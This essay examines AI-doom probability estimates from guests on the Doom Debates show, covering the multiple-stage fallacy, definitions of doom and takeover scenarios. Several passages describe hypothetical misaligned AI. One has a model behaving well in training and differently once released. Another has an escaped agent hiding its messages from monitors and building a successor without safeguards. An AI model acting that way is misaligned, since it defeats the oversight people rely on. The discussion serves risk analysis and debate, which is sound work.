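Matthew Adelstein, the blogger who expects alignment by default, reaches his 2.6% by a similar route, with more care. He gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70% that they turn out aligned by default, 70% that people solve alignment if they don't, 60% that a near miss then leads people to shut the AI down, and 20% that it couldn't kill or disempower everyone anyway:

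0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

The usual reply to such calculations comes from Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Its main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than Silver had assumed, so the later probabilities should be higher.

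Yudkowsky identifies two more errors. People forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome, and they avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

How much the first error matters depends on how far the stops rise and fall together. Suppose there is an even chance that we live in a hopeful world, where each of the eleven stops has a 30% chance of being true, or in a hopeless one, where they are all false. Each stop still has a 15% chance overall, but now:

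0.5 × 0.70¹¹ + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 51%

The passenger's answers haven't changed, but her P(doom) has tripled. Something similar is plausible for the real stops. If AI companies are careless, there is less reason for optimism about safeguards, pace and superalignment.

Adelstein does correctly state his probabilities as conditional on the earlier steps failing. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the odds for cryonics Yudkowsky had called an egregious example of the fallacy, made the same defence and asked for more evidence that the method misleads people before anyone called it a fallacy. He has a point, since multiplying conditional probabilities is a rule of probability theory. But it is hard to imagine the earlier failures when estimating a later step. By Adelstein's fourth step, alignment by default and deliberate work on alignment have both failed, so people have already done much worse than he expects.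 It is doubtful that they would still have a 60% chance of reacting well to a near miss. If he lowered that to 30%, and the chance of solving alignment to 50%, his answer would be 7.6%.

Doomers can make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many routes to an event can make it seem more likely than it is. Eleven independent routes to extinction at 15% each would give a P(doom) of 83%, but such a list shouldn't persuade anyone either.

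The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try to avoid these problems by using only four layers of protection. Humanity survives if a scientific barrier keeps AI from becoming extremely powerful, if people ban the research, if powerful AIs have goals that lead them to leave us alone, or if people can reliably detect and disable AIs without such goals. They assign each layer a probability, assuming the earlier ones have failed. The ban is a useful addition because none of Shapira's eleven stops is devoted to a pause, his own main hope.

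Someone who gives every layer a 90% chance of working gets a P(doom) of 0.01%, and someone who gives each a 10% chance gets 66%. Cappelen and colleagues think the first person is unreasonably confident and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. They point out that anyone who thinks extremely powerful AI has a 20% chance of being built must be at least 75% confident that at least one of the last two layers will work to keep their P(doom) below 5%.

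That is a good challenge to confident optimists. But the 5% depends partly on the number of layers. A person who answers 50% every time gets 6.25% with four layers and about 0.05% with eleven stops. The four-layer model also has no equivalent of stop 9, so it treats an AI with safe goals as survival, whatever its owners do with it.

### What counts as doom

People's estimates also referred to different outcomes, as the comments on Robins's first post show. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who took part in the 2023 study behind the 0.12% figure, said the study had asked about literal extinction. His own P(doom) was 20% to 30%, but he put extinction below 5%. Most of the difference came from futures in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose control of what happens next.

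Another commenter, Jeroen Willems, looked up the study and found that its definition was somewhat wider. It also counted a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. More seriously, he noticed that the 0.12%, which Robins had used for his strongest discount, came from forecasters the study had deliberately recruited for their scepticism about AI risk. Robins's 2026 figure of 0.88% comes from a later survey, though it measures mass death and would not count a loss of control that killed no one.

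Lukas Finnveden added that even the study's wider definition of catastrophe leaves out a likely case, in which an AI takes all power but keeps more than a million people alive. Shapira would count that as a catastrophe if humanity lost nearly all the value of its future. Cappelen and colleagues would count it only if people could no longer make meaningful choices about their own lives. They exclude cases where AIs only hold political control.

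Robins is at the relaxed end of this range. He is a utilitarian who cares about pleasure and pain, and in 2025 he wrote that being ruled by a benevolent AI "seems…fine to me". That is one reason he could give stop 9 as much as 80%. Someone who agreed with all his 2026 predictions about machines, but thought losing control was a form of doom, might give stop 9 only 50%. P(doom) in the same tree would then be 56% instead of 42%.

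## Where guests got off, from 2024 to 2026

Unlike Robins and Hanania, most guests hadn't put numbers on their reasons, so Shapira had to find out by talking to them which claim, if any, explained their low P(doom). Some had one clear disagreement with him, while others accepted nearly every claim in the argument and still put P(doom) below 1%. He mostly invites people whose work he already follows, so their answers don't measure what experts in general believe.

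### Timing and morality

Robin Hanson rejected the argument because of timing. In July 2024 he told Shapira that AGI could take a hundred years, based on how fast machines have been taking over human jobs. Shapira preferred to track how many kinds of task AI can do and how well it does them. By his measure, driverless cars had made a lot of progress because they could already handle all of San Francisco, but by Hanson's they had made very little because they had replaced few drivers.

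In Hanson's model of economic history, growth has jumped several times, and he expects the next jump to cut the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to two months. But he thinks growth depends on innovations spreading, and that a small part of the world can't easily grow much faster than the rest. Shapira answered after the debate that an innovation could spread through a single giant AI in under a millisecond. He added that apes have not shared in the human economy's growth.

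Both measures have weaknesses. Job losses may lag behind what AI can do because employers adopt new tools slowly, but machines have also often impressed people years before they were reliable enough to use. The debate did identify the crux, since Hanson would have to change what he measures before he started to worry. A year later, Shapira summarized Hanson's position as a roughly 50% chance of a century without superintelligence, because Hanson had seen earlier waves of AI enthusiasm fade. That summary leaves out the growth model, which is their most interesting disagreement.

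Another economist, Scott Sumner, came on in June 2025 and got off at the claim that intelligence yields moral goodness. He argued that an unaligned AI would probably have better ethics than an aligned one. In his example, an AI that Nazis built but failed to align would feel more empathy for Jews than one that shared their values. He added that our culture is probably still making moral mistakes, which a wiser AI could correct.

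The example shows that alignment with bad people is dangerous, but an AI that doesn't share Nazi values could be indifferent to Jews and Nazis alike. Sumner's optimism is also harder to defend because he follows Richard Rorty, who rejected the idea of moral facts independent of human societies. If morality comes from human history, there is less reason to expect a mind with a different history to arrive at it.

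### Low numbers without a stop

The economist and blogger Noah Smith made a similar argument in January 2026. According to Shapira, Smith said that the most intelligent human societies don't want to kill anybody, and that France hasn't cut down its forests. A few weeks later, in his 2026 episode *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, Shapira repeated this to the streamer Destiny. Destiny thought it was a frightening example, since people farm animals and kill weaker creatures all the time.

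Destiny had already agreed that AI could far surpass people and could destroy them, but he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years below 1%. He said he was going by "vibes", because he hadn't seen AI do anything that looked like a threat to humanity. Shapira replied that he also felt good about the present, but he expects life with AI to keep improving until people can no longer switch it off.

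About fifty minutes in, Destiny gave his own reason for getting off, though he wasn't sure whether it was already one of the train's stops. He hoped for a disaster small enough to survive but bad enough to make governments take control of AI, as he thinks Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the world wary of nuclear weapons. He gave a 15% to 25% chance of such a disaster within five to ten years, and a 90% chance that people would then get AI under control.

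Those figures imply only a 1.5% to 2.5% chance that a warning comes and people still fail. They leave out the 75% to 85% chance that no warning comes. In some of those futures, AI never becomes dangerous. In others, it becomes dangerous without a small disaster first, which is the worst case if people act only after a disaster. Destiny was treating the lack of a warning as reassuring, even though his argument relies on a warning to make people act.

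Shapira called the hope reasonable if the warning comes before an ordinary laptop can run a superintelligence. After that, shutting down data centres wouldn't be enough. When Destiny asked where Shapira gets off, he said that he rides to the end. But he hopes that people will halt AI in time, which is close to Destiny's hope, and neither hope is among the train's stops.

At the end, Destiny raised his estimate to 5% over twenty years, which Shapira calls the lower edge of the "sane zone". He had started with less than 1% for human extinction from any cause within a century, and less than 5% for a catastrophe that left under a tenth of humanity alive. When Shapira asked for the final estimate, he said "AI doom" without specifying which outcome he meant, so it is unclear how far Destiny had moved, and the new figure may partly reflect a broader definition.

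The computer scientist Moshe Vardi accepted at least as much in March 2026. He sees the brain as a machine, wouldn't bet against AI matching it by 2050, and couldn't think of anything people do that machines never could. But in Shapira's episode *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, he put the chance of extinction by 2050 below 1%. He gave a 50% chance that humanity would be "screwed", meaning mass unemployment, political resentment, and people who no longer need to think hard and have little to live for.

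Shapira tried to separate whether AI could kill everyone from whether it would. He described a network of data centres equal to a hundred million geniuses, and a hacker who orders it to kill all humans. Vardi said people wouldn't build a system that accepts such an order, just as they require two people to launch a nuclear missile. Shapira asked him to suppose it existed anyway. Vardi objected that this was now a very conditional probability, then moved on to climate change and never said whether the attack would work.

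Vardi's low number therefore seems to depend on safeguards (stop 5). That is odd, because he also complains that US AI companies chase profit with no regulation or liability and that society has no say in where the technology goes. He says we would have to be "incredible idiots" to let it run amok, but his own account of the industry gives some reason to fear that we will.

Vardi signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement because of the lack of control. The statement calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. He told Shapira that he didn't necessarily agree with every line and mainly wanted society to have some say over the technology. So signing the statement doesn't necessarily mean that someone has a high P(doom).

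### Israetel's many reasons

Unlike Destiny, Mike Israetel got off at many stops. In Shapira's May 2025 episode *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira*, they discussed whether AI would cooperate with people and whether it would keep them around to study, and they agreed to disagree. When he came back a year later, Israetel gave his P(doom) as a "bunch of zeros repeating" with a one somewhere after them. He had predicted that superintelligence could arrive as early as 2026, so he wasn't sceptical about the technology.

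Israetel thinks a superintelligence would be too wise to spend its life making paperclips. He said that even people can overrule their impulses. A thirsty man in an airport, for example, doesn't run past customs officers to reach a drinking fountain. A machine that controls its own design should be better at this. Shapira agreed that an intelligent agent can weigh many goals and reflect on them. But we can describe any such mixture as one complicated goal, and the ability to reflect doesn't determine which goals are in it.

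Israetel answered that the AI would start with good values because developers would put them there, and he pointed to how kind today's models are. But he had also said that a superintelligence with bad motives would pretend to love people until the very end. If he is right about that, kind behaviour won't be good evidence of good values in a superintelligence, where it matters most. Today's models may be too weak to keep up such an act, so their kindness could still be some evidence of good values.

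They also disagreed about where morality comes from. Shapira said that people became moral because they depend on one another, and even a dictator has to sleep. An AI that could control everything itself wouldn't face that pressure. Israetel brought up Stalin, who killed his own generals and held on to power for decades, but Shapira said that even he had to play politics. Israetel then argued that war is almost never worthwhile and that the AI would do better to trade, though he conceded that by 2040 people would have only a "very tiny" amount to offer. His other main reason for thinking an AI would keep people alive was that it would want to study them, because nothing else in the solar system is as complex. Curiosity might lead an AI to keep people alive, but it could keep them in a zoo, and Shapira counts permanent life as powerless zoo animals as doom.

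When Shapira asked why he was getting off at so many stops, Israetel said that this was exactly why his number was so low. Each reason had only about a 1% chance of being wrong, and for doom they would all have to be wrong. With three reasons, that gives:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million

But Israetel's reasons aren't independent, since nearly all of them depend on a superintelligence being wise in a way people would recognise. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it won't be, and that all three reasons fail together in that case. Each is still 99% likely to hold, but the chance of doom is 1%, ten thousand times higher than if the reasons were independent.

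On 19 May 2026, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Shapira that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values "even if it starts off kind of nasty". This goes further than Israetel's view because it doesn't require developers to get the starting values right. But people would have to survive the nasty stage to benefit from the compassionate one. Goertzel presented the convergence as a possibility, which is a weak reason for wanting to build AGI faster.

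### A guest who expects replacement and welcomes it

The accelerationist blogger Lumpenspace is hard to place on the train. In Shapira's June 2026 episode *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, he gave about a 30% chance that no biological humans will be left, probably within two generations or so. He said people would be "superseded", and he was fine with that. If doom means a universe with nothing of value, his P(doom) is close to zero.

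Shapira thought Lumpenspace was saying that intelligence tends toward morality, which Lumpenspace repeatedly denied. Lumpenspace thinks a superintelligence might build a world that looks horrible to us, but that it won't have boring goals. He argues that more intelligent animals have more complicated aims, that people try to become more intelligent, and that a machine pursuing only paperclips would lose to one that kept improving its mind. He also said that a modern city would have terrified an early human ancestor, and that he is glad our ancestors couldn't align us with their values.

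Shapira is open to non-human descendants but thinks Lumpenspace would accept nearly anything that won. He guessed that at least a fifth of the people who ever lived would broadly approve of modern life if they heard a full description of it. He doesn't expect us to feel that way about a universe full of paperclips. He also argued that a paperclip maximiser could seek intelligence to beat its rivals and then go back to making paperclips. Lumpenspace replied that becoming more intelligent changes what an agent wants.

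Human evolution gives Lumpenspace's position some support. Natural selection selected for reproduction, yet it produced people who enjoy art and use contraception. But this is also a reason to worry about alignment, because selecting for one thing produced minds that want another. Whether the new goals are better depends on who is judging, and the two men have a moral disagreement about it that forecasts could not settle.

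### Three claims at LessOnline

On 6 June 2026, at the LessOnline gathering in Berkeley, Shapira (2026) reduced the case for doom to three claims: that godlike superintelligence is coming soon, that we won't align the first ones, and that even with aligned superintelligence the equilibrium is lethal. He borrowed the format from the web series *Surrounded*, in which one person debates a circle of opponents in turn. Each claim got about fifteen minutes, and a challenger had to leave when half the audience raised their flags.

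The three claims are more than a shortened list, because the third is a second route to doom. Let s be the probability that godlike AI comes soon, a the probability that the first ones are aligned if it does, and w the probability that aligned ones still bring about a lethal conflict. If unaligned ones always kill everybody, then:

P(doom) = s × [(1 − a) + a × w]

Someone who puts s at 80% and a at 50% gets a P(doom) of 40% if w is zero and 60% if w is 50%. The third claim therefore matters most to people who are optimistic about alignment, such as Roko Mijic, who thinks alignment is easy but fears the fighting.

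The first claim was hard to attack because Shapira defined "soon" broadly. He said 2036 would count and even 2050 would be "pretty soon". One participant argued that AI might soon write code better than any person and still be far from godlike, because new data centres and physical experiments take time. He doubted that godlike AI would come within ten years but was unsure about twenty, which left little disagreement between him and Shapira.

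For the second claim, Shapira compared an AI in training to a student who gets an A by finding clues to the answers without learning the subject. Developers would see good behaviour and release the AI, which would then behave differently. A challenger named Ishan said this assumed that AIs start out wanting to kill people and learn to hide it. He thinks a new model starts out blank, and that today's failures come from developers accidentally rewarding the wrong thing.

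Shapira could have said that the cheating student has no hidden wish to do harm either. If training rewards looking good, a model can learn to look good without learning to care, and Ishan's accidental rewards are an example of this. Instead, Shapira switched to arguing that even if some AIs are nice, superintelligent programs that copy themselves and seize resources will eventually spread everywhere, just as life spread across the Earth. Ishan asked for evidence that they would. The audience sent him off while Shapira was still answering, so neither argument got a proper test.

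The next challenger, Slava, expected future AI to work in teams of agents whose messages people could read and monitor. Shapira agreed that such a team would be easier to inspect, but not that this would keep people safe. He argued that an escaped agent trying to copy itself would have a reason to stop writing messages people could read, and that it might build a successor without its own safeguards.

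Shapira had the most trouble defending the third claim. He compared a world with many aligned superintelligences to one where fifty countries are building nuclear weapons and one country is about to finish a missile shield, so its rivals must attack now or never. He conceded that the danger would go away if a single aligned AI took a decisive lead and kept the peace. William, another challenger, said this was the likely outcome on Shapira's own assumptions, because if AI improves itself very fast, the first aligned superintelligence needs only a month's lead to stop the others.

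Shapira answered that his claim was about a world with several centres of power. Marius pointed out that the claim as written assumed only alignment, and that Shapira had to defend any added assumption that made his case easier. When asked whether one company would probably pull ahead, Shapira said he hadn't thought about it and could go either way. The third claim therefore depends on a fourth, that nobody gains a decisive lead, for which he had no argument that day.

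He may have a better answer than the one he gave. He told William that he tends to think foom will happen fast, but the notes to his later interview with Peter Clarke, another challenger, list his P(foom) as 10%. If that is his overall estimate of a rapid takeoff, a long contest between several AIs becomes much more likely and the third claim looks stronger. But he would also have to give up much of what he told William.

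The flags determined only when a speaker had to leave, and the audience never voted on the claims. Shapira told the crowd not to take the flags personally, since some were probably aimed at his own answers.

### Who changed their minds

Robins is no longer the only guest to have changed his views. Destiny's P(doom) rose, and Vardi said during his episode that he was revising his beliefs. He had pictured doom as an AI deciding to destroy humanity, but was now more worried about people losing control of a conflict fought with AI. Doom Debates introduced Noah Smith in January 2026 as an optimist about both lives and jobs, and on 17 March Shapira brought him back to explain why his P(doom) had gone up tenfold. The size of that change depends on his starting estimate, since a tenfold rise could be from 0.1% to 1% or from 5% to 50%.

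A guest's statements at the end of an episode are also a poor test of whether the debate worked. Eneasz Brodski told Shapira that he had once argued for the existence of God and lost his faith over several months, not because of any single conversation. He thought the New Atheists' public debates had been more like a sport for the audience, and had changed many minds anyway. Shapira's episodes might work the same way, but one can't tell from the guests' numbers whether they do.

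To address "train fatigue," Brodski proposed debating only a guest's one or two main stops. This would have suited Hanson, whose disagreement Shapira could identify in advance, but not Destiny, who didn't know his main reason until he had heard most of the argument. A long list also makes it tempting to assign people to familiar stops, as Shapira did when he misread Lumpenspace. He discovered the mistake quickly because he had put the view into his own words and let his guest correct it. That habit may be more useful than the list, and it works equally well in debates that don't use the list.

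Shapira credits David Duvenaud's April 2025 episode with changing his mind about gradual disempowerment, the clearest change of mind on the show. Duvenaud convinced him of another route to doom, whereas the stops are reasons to expect survival. There has been no comparable change of mind toward expecting survival.
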